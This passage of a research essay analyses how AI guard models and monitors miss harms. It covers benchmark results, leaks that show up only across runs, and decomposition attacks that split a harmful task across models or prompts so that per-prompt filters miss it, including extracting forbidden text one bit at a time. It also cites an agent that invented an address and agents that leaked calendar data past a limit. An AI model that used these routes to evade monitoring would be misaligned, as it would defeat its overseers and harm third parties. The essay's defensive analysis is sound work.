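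Without the descriptions, a Llama guard model with 8 billion parameters caught every leak of a user's personal information, 35% of leaked access keys, and no more than about 6% of any other kind of risk. With the descriptions, it caught 82% of leaked access keys but still less than 9% of each of those ten other kinds. Chen and colleagues suggest that specialised guards have seen too few complex, multi-step attacks in training.

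Many general models had the opposite problem. Without descriptions, Qwen3-14B flagged at least 75% of the runs in every risk category, but also 86% of the harmless ones. When asked to sort runs into four named risk groups or a harmless group, it misjudged only 16% of the harmless runs and still sorted most kinds of risky run correctly. GPT-5 mini also raised fewer false alarms when sorting, but it put fewer than one run in five in the right group for 11 of the 12 kinds of risk. Without descriptions, it had flagged at least 79% of the runs of every kind. These swings suggest that the models' judgments depend heavily on how the question is asked, which is a poor sign for their ability to catch harms that the question leaves out.

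TraceSafe is only indirect evidence about new combinations. Its risks come from a specific alteration to a run, not from harmless steps that add up to harm, and the researchers didn't withhold any category from the models' training. Some of the failures may also have little to do with judging harm, because performance correlated strongly (0.80) with skill at reading structured data and hardly at all (0.05) with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training.

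Guard models cover even familiar harms unevenly. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, ran 14 of them on 79,331 text prompts. On average, the guards caught 78% of prompts about suicide and self-harm but only 43% of threats. The 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard caught 81% of violent prompts and 12% of profane ones. Some of these gaps may reflect differences in the guards' rules, since a guard whose rules allow swearing is right to let it through. The prompts involve no agents, and Harsh and colleagues did not test categories that the guards had never seen.

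*LPG* (2026) describes a more direct test in which researchers removed rules from three guard models. With the full rules, the models' F1 scores (which fall when a guard misses unsafe cases or flags safe ones) were 26.9%, 55.1% and 56.6%. With no rules, every score fell below 6% because the guards classified nearly everything as safe.

The researchers then deleted only the rule that each unsafe sample broke, which made "safe" the correct answer. Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to safe in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first, while DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guard, did so in only 36%. A company that dropped a rule on purpose wants this change, but the same change lets a harm through if the company never thought of the rule, and the guard cannot distinguish the two cases. DynaGuard's tendency to keep its verdict might therefore catch some unlisted harms, but it would also block work that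 the company has decided to allow.

A test in *StepShield* (2026) gives a more hopeful result for agents. Removing one category's examples from a language-model judge's prompt lowered its rate of early intervention by only 0.02 on average. Fixed text patterns did worse, losing 0.07 on average and 0.14 on supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other programs rely on. But the judge's training data very probably covered supply-chain attacks. The result shows that the judge can recognise a known harm without examples in its prompt, which is easier than recognising an unknown one.

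Developers can also keep extending the list. *BraveGuard* (2026) describes a guard that learns new risk categories and attack patterns from published research. Its F1 score was 62.18% with a fixed list and 78.94% with the additions. Extending the list shortens the time a harm stays off it, but someone still has to discover the harm and publish their findings first.

A longer list gives the guard more rules to search through to find the right one. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RePolicy*, trained a guard to choose rules from a library before it judges a run. Its average F1 score over six benchmarks rose from 86.1 with 10 rules to 88.1 with 40, then levelled off. A version trained without choosing rules scored 85.8, so most of the guard's accuracy didn't depend on finding the right rule. That might help with unlisted harms, but the researchers matched every training run to a rule,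 adding or revising rules where necessary, so the guard never had to learn what to do when no rule fits.

One of the six benchmarks, *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), is especially relevant because its harms involve no attacker. It contains 596 runs, averaging 24 steps, and 430 of them are risky. In one, a lookup of a hotel's address fails and the agent invents an address. On this benchmark, Jiang and colleagues found an F1 score of only 3 for ShieldGemma-9B, a guard model, while all ten general language models scored above 84. A guard that flagged every run in the full benchmark would also score about 84, so the high scores are less impressive than they look.

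Wang and colleagues classify a failure by its cause rather than by the harm that follows. Their questions include whether the user authorised the action, whether the agent followed the required process, and whether the evidence supports what it claims. These questions can apply to a harm nobody has listed. Asking them wouldn't stop the manager who wants the official removed, because he authorised everything and his agent made no mistakes.

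### A leak that no single run reveals

Some violations don't appear in any single action sequence, even if the monitor has a complete record of it. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that finds times for a team meeting. It may tell people when its user is free or busy, but not why. In one run, the user is busy with an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers 10 o'clock. In another, the user is busy with a confidential interview and the assistant offers 11 o'clock, even though the free and busy slots are exactly the same.

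Either offer is fine on its own, since the user is free at both times. But if the assistant's choice depends on the hidden reason, someone who knows its habits could learn about the interview.

A *trace property* is a condition that each run meets or breaks by itself, such as "the assistant never sends the title of a calendar entry". The scheduling rule is a *hyperproperty*, a condition on a set of runs. Here it concerns pairs:

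If runs *r* and *r*′ have the same request and the same authorised information, then disclosure(*r*) = disclosure(*r*′).

Pandey and colleagues call this the purpose condition, by which they mean that the assistant discloses only what its task authorises. The condition doesn't concern a user's hidden aim, so their result doesn't rule out a monitor inferring that someone is planning a bribe.

Their central theorem is that a monitor that judges one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation of the purpose condition. A single run always makes the same disclosure as itself, so on its own it always satisfies the condition. Any alarm about a single run would therefore be false, so such a monitor can never raise one, however capable its model is.

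Under the theorem, a developer can detect violations only by accepting some false alarms, auditing the agent afterwards on matched cases, or comparing runs as they happen. Most real monitors already allow some false alarms, so the theorem matters less in practice than the word "impossibility" suggests. Even comparing runs isn't conclusive, because an agent that chooses at random between two free slots will sometimes offer different ones without leaking anything. Pandey and colleagues prove that no finite number of runs is enough to determine with certainty, for every possible agent, whether a violation occurred.

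A company can also prevent the leak by giving the assistant only the user's free and busy times. The assistant then can't reveal why a slot is busy, but it also won't know when the reason is a lunch the user would happily move. The company could instead require the assistant to offer the earliest free slot, so that a single run would show any departure from the rule.

### Nine judges and two live agents

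Pandey and colleagues tested nine language models on the scheduling leak, running each of ten scenarios three times per model. When the models judged one action at a time, eight never blocked a leaking run. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked at least one action in 3 of 30 leaking trials, but also in 1 of 30 trials with no leak. All nine always blocked an obvious violation, forwarding data to an outsider.

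When the same models saw both runs together, eight of them flagged the leak in all 30 trials and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17. But the reported counts for these comparisons cover only leaking pairs, so we can't tell from them how often the models would flag a harmless difference, such as a random choice between free slots.

Such a comparison can easily go wrong, as the researchers' own audit of Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows. Their first analysis reported a significant leak, but the agent had offered identical slots in both conditions. The software had counted a word that happened to appear more often in one condition. The researchers ultimately found no leak in 80 scheduling trials, which puts the true rate below 3.7% with 95% confidence.

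They also tested a failure that a single run can reveal. An agent was allowed to disclose calendar information only up to an agreed limit, and each disclosure was acceptable on its own. Without a guard, Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the stated purpose, it exceeded the limit in 20 of 60, a difference well within chance. With a guard that added up the disclosures and refused any that would exceed the limit, it never exceeded it. That guard blocked none of 120 harmless control runs. Another agent, Gemma-4, stayed within the limit even without a guard.

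This is good evidence for keeping a running total, but not against the purpose rule, because the guard that failed judged each action separately and did not infer the purpose of the actions together. The guard that succeeded already had the quantity to count and its limit, so the relevant harm was on its list.

### Searching for bad combinations in advance

Pandey and colleagues also built AL-Synth, a program that looks for harmful combinations before an agent encounters them. A developer describes the possible actions, the conditions under which each is allowed, and a global policy that must always hold. A solver then searches for the shortest sequence in which every action is allowed but the result breaks the policy. For the scheduling leak, it runs two copies of the system and looks for cases where the inputs match but the disclosures differ. It can also search only for sequences that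 a particular monitor would miss.

On one small model with 11 actions, AL-Synth found a shortest bad sequence in under a tenth of a second, even when it looked up to 12 steps ahead. Listing all 29,337 bad sequences at seven steps took 118 seconds. Its results matched those of an exhaustive search on small models, but the researchers haven't shown that it can handle a real company's systems.

In DATABASE, a developer could give the solver the rule that every financial table must have a recent copy. The solver would then find that turning off the backups and deleting the table breaks the rule, even if nobody had thought of that combination. It would find the problem with the archive only if someone had included the nightly clean-up job in the description of the system, and the plan to remove the strict official only if the policy prohibited it. With a solver, nobody has to list the combinations,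 but someone still has to describe the system and decide which results are unacceptable. For the scheduling rule, that includes deciding what information the task authorises and which differences between disclosures matter.

### Limits that don't need a list of harms

A company can also restrict an agent without predicting what might go wrong. The simplest method is a cap on a running total, like the one that worked for Qwen3-30B. If an agent can pay out at most €5,000 a week without review, a scheme that nobody foresaw can't cost the company more than that in weekly payments. This limit holds even though the company can't estimate how likely such a scheme is.

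Caps have the same weakness as the $10,000 threshold for cash reports, because people can stay below them or split a job between accounts. They also interrupt honest users with large jobs, and someone still has to choose what to count. A cap on payments wouldn't protect the strict official, because the manager needs only one modest contract.

Anomaly detection looks for sequences that are rare in ordinary work. In the earlier example of a million sequences, if a monitor flagged the most unusual 1%, only one flag in 100 would be correct, even if the monitor caught every harmful sequence. Many of the false alarms involve people whose jobs include rare tasks, such as an engineer who retires a database once every few years. The monitor might not flag an attacker who copies common office routines.

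Unusualness is therefore a better reason to ask about or delay an action than to block it. A delay can also expose an interaction that nobody predicted. If the engineer renames the refund table and waits 30 days before deleting it, the clean-up job may treat the original as gone and remove the archive copy while the renamed table still exists. The company can then discover the mistake in time if someone checks the archive before the final deletion. But honest work is sometimes urgent, such as when the company has promised to erase customers' details by a certain date.

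A reversibility rule goes further and allows an action only if someone can undo it. It works well for renaming tables and preparing payments. But it also blocks work that is meant to be permanent, such as the promised erasure, and sending emails, which no one can take back after the recipient has read them. The rule also depends on correctly predicting whether an action can be undone. The engineer's deletion looked reversible because of the archive copy, until the clean-up job ran.

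Developers could instead penalise an agent for every change it makes beyond what would have happened anyway. If *V* is the value of the task, *D* the size of the change and λ the weight of the penalty, the agent would choose the plan with the highest *V* − λ*D*. But *D* is hard to measure. If it counts altered files, moving a whole company to a new database is a far larger change than hiring the sister's consultancy. To reverse that order, a developer would have to give extra weight to changes in who decides a permit, which requires having already thought of the harm.

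A cap is the easiest of these limits for most companies to justify, because honest users can see it in advance and ask for an increase. Delays are worth adding where waiting causes few problems. Both can reduce the damage from a new kind of harm before anyone understands it, although neither identifies it.

### A test of real generalisation

Researchers could test whether a monitor recognises new harms by withholding entire combinations of actions from its training examples, written rules, candidate goals and prohibited end states. For instance, the training examples might include many runs that change backups and many that delete tables, but no harmful run that does both. Because a language model may already have been trained on text about a known harm, some combinations should be new, written after the model's training ended by people who didn't build the monitor.

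Tests of new harmful combinations should use familiar tools first and unfamiliar ones later, to separate failures caused by the tools from failures caused by the harm. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measures familiarity as the share of tool calls in the test that use a tool from the harmless training runs. In one of its settings, researchers withhold a whole domain together with its tools, so the share is zero. A detector that fails there may have been confused by the tools instead of the harm.

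Each harmful run also needs a harmless counterpart, or a monitor could score well by flagging everything unfamiliar. Besides the matched runs in StepGuard's training data, Zheng and colleagues include a separate harmless run that uses the same tools. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), which tests guards for images, shows how to score such pairs by judging the same image under two policies that require different verdicts and counting the pair as correct only if both verdicts are right. In a test for agents, people who could see the full sequence and its consequences would decide which run was harmful, since no written rule would cover the combination.

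Good evidence would be a monitor that catches unlisted combinations almost as often as listed ones at the same false-positive rate, measured on unusual honest work. Researchers would have to count combinations rather than individual tasks, because several tasks built from one template mostly repeat the same test. If a monitor caught the harm in 18 of 20 withheld templates, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%, so a convincing test would need several times as many templates.

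## When the last step happens outside the monitored system

A monitor can miss a harm even when its lists include the right purpose and end state, if the step that completes the harm happens outside the system it monitors. This could happen in three versions of PERMIT.

In the dinner version, the manager schedules the consultancy's fee through the agent, then takes the official to dinner and tells him that the fee depends on the permit. The agent's record ends with an ordinary payment and doesn't include the dinner conversation. In the two-provider version, the manager uses one company's agent to find the officials and their relatives' consultancies, and another company's agent to draft the contract and schedule the fee. Every step leaves a record, but neither company's monitor has all the records. In the delayed version, the firm keeps the list of relatives in a folder. A year later, a new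 manager finds the list and uses it to decide whom to pay.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case in which a person carried out the harmful last steps himself, outside the chat. In January 2025, an attacker detonated a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel. He had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but he never asked it how to build a bomb.

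### What each rule loses

When the last step happens outside the monitored system, the monitor has to apply the purpose rule to an incomplete record. In the earlier calculation, all four PERMIT requests together raised the probability of bribery to 5.7%. If the manager pays the fee from his own banking app, the record ends with the draft contract and the probability stays at 1.5%. If he divides the four requests between two providers, the requests in one record have a combined likelihood ratio of 10 and those in the other have a ratio of 6, so the two monitors estimate 1.0% and 0.6%.

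In the delayed version, there is no harmful purpose to infer, because nobody intended a bribe when the agent compiled the list. The first manager may have wanted it for a conflict-of-interest review.

The outcome rule has to forecast what a person will do out of sight. Call the unseen step *u*, and suppose the harm can happen only through *u*. Then

P(harm | *h*ₜ) = Σ P(*g* | *h*ₜ) × P(*u* | *g*, *h*ₜ) × P(harm | *u*, *g*, *h*ₜ), summed over every possible purpose *g*.

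The middle factor is the probability that someone with purpose *g* takes the unseen step. In DATABASE, suppose the thief has the agent turn off the backups and shorten the log retention period, then deletes the table himself from his own terminal. When the agent finishes, the refund records still exist. Whether they are then deleted depends on what the employee does next, which depends on his purpose. The outcome rule therefore needs an estimate of that purpose even when the agent's record is complete.

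A company can partly avoid estimating purpose by prohibiting a dangerous condition that comes before the harm, such as a financial table with no recent backup. A monitor can check for that condition without predicting who will delete what. No similar condition comes before the dinner, because paying a drainage consultant doesn't put a firm in a dangerous state.

### The last visible step

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a system run and halting it before it breaks the rule. Firewalls work this way, as do the parts of an operating system that control access to files. Such a monitor has a record only of the steps so far, with no information about what the system will do next or might have done instead.

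The rule must therefore meet three requirements. It must judge each run by itself, which excludes the scheduling leak that appears only when someone compares runs. Once a run has broken the rule, no later step may undo the violation, because the system might stop at that point. And every forbidden run must break the rule after a finite number of steps, so that there is a point at which the monitor can act. Rules that meet all three are called safety properties, and they state that some bad thing never happens. Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor only has to record whether the system has read a file, and halts the system if it later tries to send a message.

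Some safety properties are still unenforceable, because the monitor also needs enough control to prevent the bad step. Schneider considers a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a shared resource. A monitor can't enforce this rule by halting the program, because time keeps passing. The monitor also needs complete information about the steps it judges. If a system has several ways to send a message, the rule against sending works only if the monitor covers all of them. Neither condition holds for the conversation at dinner, which the monitor can't observe or interrupt.

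Two managers could have identical records up to the scheduled fee, even though only one of them attaches the condition at dinner. The monitor must treat them alike, so to guarantee that no bribe takes place, it has to stop both at the fee or earlier. The last step the monitor can see is therefore its last chance to act, even if that step is harmless in itself. Schneider points out that enforcing a stricter rule always enforces a looser one too, but may also forbid acceptable runs. In the extreme case, a monitor could prevent every violation by forbidding every run.

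Schneider's result concerns guarantees, whereas a monitor with a threshold accepts that it will miss some harm. But such a monitor still has to decide how seriously to take an early step when the user may never come back. At the draft contract in PERMIT, the earlier figures give a risk of harm of about 1.3%. If the monitor gets no further chance, allowing the contract has an expected cost of about €650, and asking the compliance officer about €230. Suppose that waiting for the fee request would lower the expected cost to €150, because its timing tells the monitor more. If *r* is the probability that the manager finishes the job elsewhere, waiting costs

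650*r* + 150(1 − *r*).

This is less than €230 only if *r* is below 16%. If many users are likely to finish elsewhere, the monitor should therefore question users sooner, which means it will also question more users who are honest.

Another of Schneider's examples suggests an easier precaution. A monitor can stop a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except delivering the service, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller can stop acting altogether. Likewise, a monitor can't enforce a promise to restore a backup next week or to disclose a family connection after the payment. But it can block the deletion of the table until a copy exists, or the scheduling of the fee until the disclosure is on file. When a company relies on someone to do something later, it should try to require that act before the last step its monitor controls.

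### Harm assembled from safe answers

The two-provider version can defeat monitors that make no mistakes. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) paired strong models that refuse malicious tasks with weak ones that are easier to misuse. Many malicious tasks combine a hard part that looks innocent with an easy part that doesn't, so an attacker can give the hard part to the strong model and the easy part to the weak one.

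One experiment used 300 tasks that called for a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, the strong model, wrote a sound program, and a weaker model then added the flaw. Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone, and Llama 2 70B succeeded in at most 3.3% of tasks, even when it did both parts itself. Together they succeeded in 42.7%, so the gain came from combining the models rather than from splitting the task. The gain was smaller when the weaker model was already fairly capable, as with Mistral 7B, which succeeded in 24.3% of tasks alone and 49.7% with Claude 3 Opus.

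These models are now old, Claude 3 Opus wrote the test questions, and GPT-4 judged the results without checks by security experts. Later models may behave differently, but the structure of the problem hasn't changed. The company that runs the strong model is asked for secure code and supplies it. Nothing in the request indicates a prohibited purpose to the company's monitor, and the program is harmless when delivered. When a task had no obvious split, Jones and colleagues had the weak model invent related harmless exercises for the strong model to solve. The weak model then used the solutions as examples, so the strong model's provider never received any part of the real task.

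*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives an earlier theoretical argument for why checking each answer can't prevent this. A forbidden text consists of permitted pieces and a structure that joins them. If the user requests each piece in a separate conversation, a check on any one conversation has no access to the others or to the structure. Even if a filter allowed only two answers, such as "yes" and "no", a user could still recover a forbidden text by asking about its digital encoding one bit at a time, provided the model follows the instructions and nothing blocks the questions.

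Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the argument has a practical limit, because the user has to know how the pieces fit together. Someone who can arrange single letters into a forbidden text already has the text, and so learns nothing from the model. An attacker therefore gains more when most of the difficulty lies in getting the pieces than when it lies in joining them.

### A limit on what a user can learn

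A year later, an overlapping group of researchers proposed a way to measure that gain. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, compare an attacker's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question before and after a series of permitted ones. If the confidence rises from *p*₀ to *p*₁, the leakage is

*p*₁ × log(*p*₁/*p*₀).

With natural logarithms, a rise from 10% to 90% gives a leakage of about 1.98. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but its leakage is only about 0.02, because the attacker still doesn't know the answer.

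A provider could use this measure without inferring anyone's purpose or predicting what anyone will do. It would set a limit ε on the expected leakage from one answer, assuming the worst question and the best-prepared attacker. Over *k* separate questions, the total leakage is at most *k*ε plus a term for how much the answers depend on one another. Under some assumptions, that term is zero. The limit applies to the information the user receives, so it holds whatever the user later does outside the monitored system.

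Meeting the limit makes the model much less useful. In one defence the researchers describe, the model gives its real answer with probability *t* and otherwise returns nothing, where *t* is ε divided by the largest expected leakage from any single answer. Suppose that largest leakage is 2 and the provider will tolerate a total of 1 over 50 questions. Then ε is 0.02 and *t* is 1%, so wherever the defence applies, honest users and attackers alike get blanks for 99 of every 100 answers. The researchers also prove a bound on how much an honest user can learn under any defence that meets the limit. She can learn a lot only if she wants to know something different from what the attacker wants, or if the answers would make the attacker more confident of something harmless. A student who needs the same fact as an attacker is therefore refused the same help.

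The limit also depends on knowing *k*, and someone who opens ten accounts can ask ten times as many questions. The measure covers only knowledge, so it doesn't apply to an agent that schedules the fee in PERMIT, because doing so doesn't teach the manager anything.

In the accompanying experiment, splitting a question leaked more information on average than a jailbreak in all four comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in three. With one attacking model, average leakage on biology questions was 0.95 for split questions and 0.43 for the jailbreak, and the safety filter flagged the split questions less often. But Brown and colleagues found that strong models usually answer questions from this test set when asked directly, and that splitting them makes the answers worse. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how much a real attacker gains by splitting questions.

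### A record for each user

Brown and colleagues built a harder test by generating 4,800 candidate questions and keeping those that strong models could answer, safety-trained models refused and weak models got wrong. This left 50 multiple-choice biology questions and some on cybersecurity. When an attacker asked the biology questions directly, GPT-5 refused nearly all of them and gave the right answer 1.3% of the time. The best jailbreak raised this to 18.7%. When the attacker instead split each question into several and had a weak model combine GPT-5's answers, the weak model was right 50.6% of the time.

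A guard model that checked for the attackers one prompt at a time had an AUC of 0.60 on the split questions, barely better than guessing. Training it on examples of the same attack raised the AUC to 0.76. The harmless prompts came from splitting questions on similar subjects that models normally answer, so recognising biology wasn't enough to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

Brown and colleagues next gave the monitor a memory for each user. The simplest version keeps up to about 100 of the most recent prompts, but an attacker can push the harmful ones out by asking many harmless questions. Their preferred version scores every prompt and keeps the 30 most suspicious, however old they are. A second model reads those 30 together and decides whether to block the user. In tests on histories of 10 to 400 prompts, this memory raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 for the trained guard and from 0.71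 to 0.86 for Llama 3 70B, a larger general model.

The larger model did worse than the trained guard until it had the record, so its improvement supports judging steps together. But attackers could still raise the false-positive rate considerably by mixing in harmless questions. The design may also be unfair to heavy users, because the 30 oddest questions from an honest user who has asked 4,000 will look worse than the 30 oddest from one who has asked 100.

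All of this assumes that the provider can link a person's questions to one account. Brown and colleagues reply that opening many accounts takes effort and may itself look suspicious. A provider could also use payment details to link accounts, since banks have to verify their customers' identities. That would help against one person who uses the same card for five accounts, but less against a group with stolen cards, and it might wrongly link colleagues who share a company card.

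A longer memory also reduces users' privacy. Thirty prompts is far less than a full history, but they are likely to include the questions people least want anyone to read, such as a parent's about poisons or an employee's about a manager's possible fraud. A provider could keep the scores and delete the text, but it would then lose the context that makes a step like the draft contract suspicious. No reasonable retention period will cover everything. In the delayed version of PERMIT, a provider would have to keep the record for a year to connect the list with the payment, and would keep millions of innocent records for each one that mattered. It makes sense to keep a small record for a limited time, and longer only where the possible harm is very large.

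### Warnings between providers

If two providers each had half of PERMIT, one could send the other its likelihood ratio of 10, and the second could multiply it by its own ratio of 6 to recover the 5.7%. To reach the earlier figure of 29%, which took the history into account, the second provider would need to know what the manager searched for. Sending only the ratio is therefore less intrusive but gives a weaker warning. Both providers would also need a way to tell that they have the same customer.

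AI companies already share some other kinds of warnings. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025, according to its report *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI take part. They may share information about weaknesses in models, threats to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. Recipients may use this information only for listed safety and security purposes.

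The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have exchanged details of security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum plans to try sharing with other AI companies too. In April 2026, three competitors, OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet, announced that they would also use the Forum to share information about Chinese-linked industrial espionage, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026).

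These arrangements could help with a group like the one behind the 2025 espionage campaign, since the agreement allows members to share information about possible attackers. They wouldn't help with PERMIT, because an ordinary bribe falls outside all three categories. Extending the agreement to every suspicious customer would be a mistake, because a false alarm at one company could get an honest person banned from all six, and that person might never learn why. Sharing is easier to justify when one provider has confirmed an attack and the potential harm is severe.

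Sharing records between providers would not cover the attack that Jones and colleagues tested. Their weak models were open-weight, so an attacker can run one on a private computer, where no provider keeps a record.

### Checks where the harm is completed

Some harms require a particular step outside the AI system, whichever system helped. For example, someone who needs synthetic DNA usually has to order it from a manufacturer, which can compare the order with the genomes of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. The manufacturer can do this whether the customer got the idea from one model, three models or a textbook. Brown and colleagues mention people who used language models at each stage of applying for remote jobs under false identities. The employer is in the best position to intervene there, because it can verify an applicant's identity before hiring.

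Such a check has the opposite weakness to the agent's monitor. The bank in PERMIT can see the payment but not the search that led to it. The US rule on reporting cash over $10,000 wouldn't apply to an ordinary transfer, and a bank has no reason to know whose sister owns a drainage consultancy. People can also split the last step, for example by dividing a DNA order among several manufacturers. Each manufacturer would then have the same problem as a monitor that sees only one request. Manufacturers could compare orders, but that would raise the same privacy and competition questions that AI companies face.

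Checking the last step is still often a better use of effort when a harm depends on something scarce, such as a controlled material, a large payment or a password to a critical system. Fewer people reach that step than ask a chatbot about the subject, so the check interrupts fewer honest users. It also catches people who never used AI. It can't replace the agent's monitor when nobody is in a position to check the last step, as when the harm comes from what the manager says at dinner.

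### How far a provider should answer

Holding AI providers responsible for every harm their models contributed to would push them towards Schneider's extreme case, in which the safest monitor forbids everything. But if they were never responsible for steps they couldn't see, they would have a reason to see as little as possible, by deleting records early and letting people open accounts freely.

It would be better to judge a provider by its decision at the last step it could see, given the records it could reasonably have kept. The provider should answer for the harm if asking, delaying or blocking could have been expected to cause less harm overall than allowing the step. This comparison must include harm to outsiders, such as the neighbours of a badly drained building site, as well as losses to the customer.

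In the dinner version of PERMIT, the estimated risk at the fee was 4.9%, and asking the compliance officer had a much lower expected loss than allowing the payment. A provider that allowed the payment without asking would be at fault, but one that asked would not be, even if the officer wrongly cleared it. The provider that supplied sound code in the experiment by Jones and colleagues would not be at fault either, nor would the one that compiled a list of relatives a year before anyone misused it.

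This standard complicates sharing because a competitor's warning makes a harm easier to foresee and so increases the recipient's responsibility. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if they fear penalties, legal liability or a loss of competitive advantage. Legally protecting companies that send warnings in good faith would carry little risk. Protecting recipients is harder to justify, because it would also excuse a company that ignored a warning.

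### Counting the cases

How much effort this deserves depends on how often attackers take the last step outside the monitored system, which the experiments don't measure. DECOMPBENCH cleared the agent's history between steps, but it didn't count how many real attackers switch accounts. The Las Vegas attack and the espionage campaign show that people do take steps away from the model or hide their purpose from it, but two well-known cases aren't enough to estimate how often this happens.

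Researchers could start from completed harms instead of suspicious accounts, using closed cases from police forces, banks and corporate investigators in which the offender used an AI system. For each case, they could record the last step the provider could see, who took the next step and how much later, and whether an honest user might have made the same requests. If about 30% of cases ended outside the provider's view, a random sample of roughly 320 would estimate that share to within five percentage points. The sample would miss uncaught offenders, and those who divided their work carefully are probably harder to catch, so the true share might be higher.

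To test whether sharing records would help catch attacks split between providers, two companies could have an independent auditor check which users banned by one for confirmed attacks also had accounts with the other. Suppose 80 of the 200 users one company had banned also had accounts with the other, which had flagged only 20 of them. The auditor could then give a monitor both companies' records for the remaining 60 and see how many it would have caught, using 60 honest users with accounts at both companies as a control. If the monitor caught few of the attackers or flagged many of the honest users, the companies would have little reason to share more than they do now.
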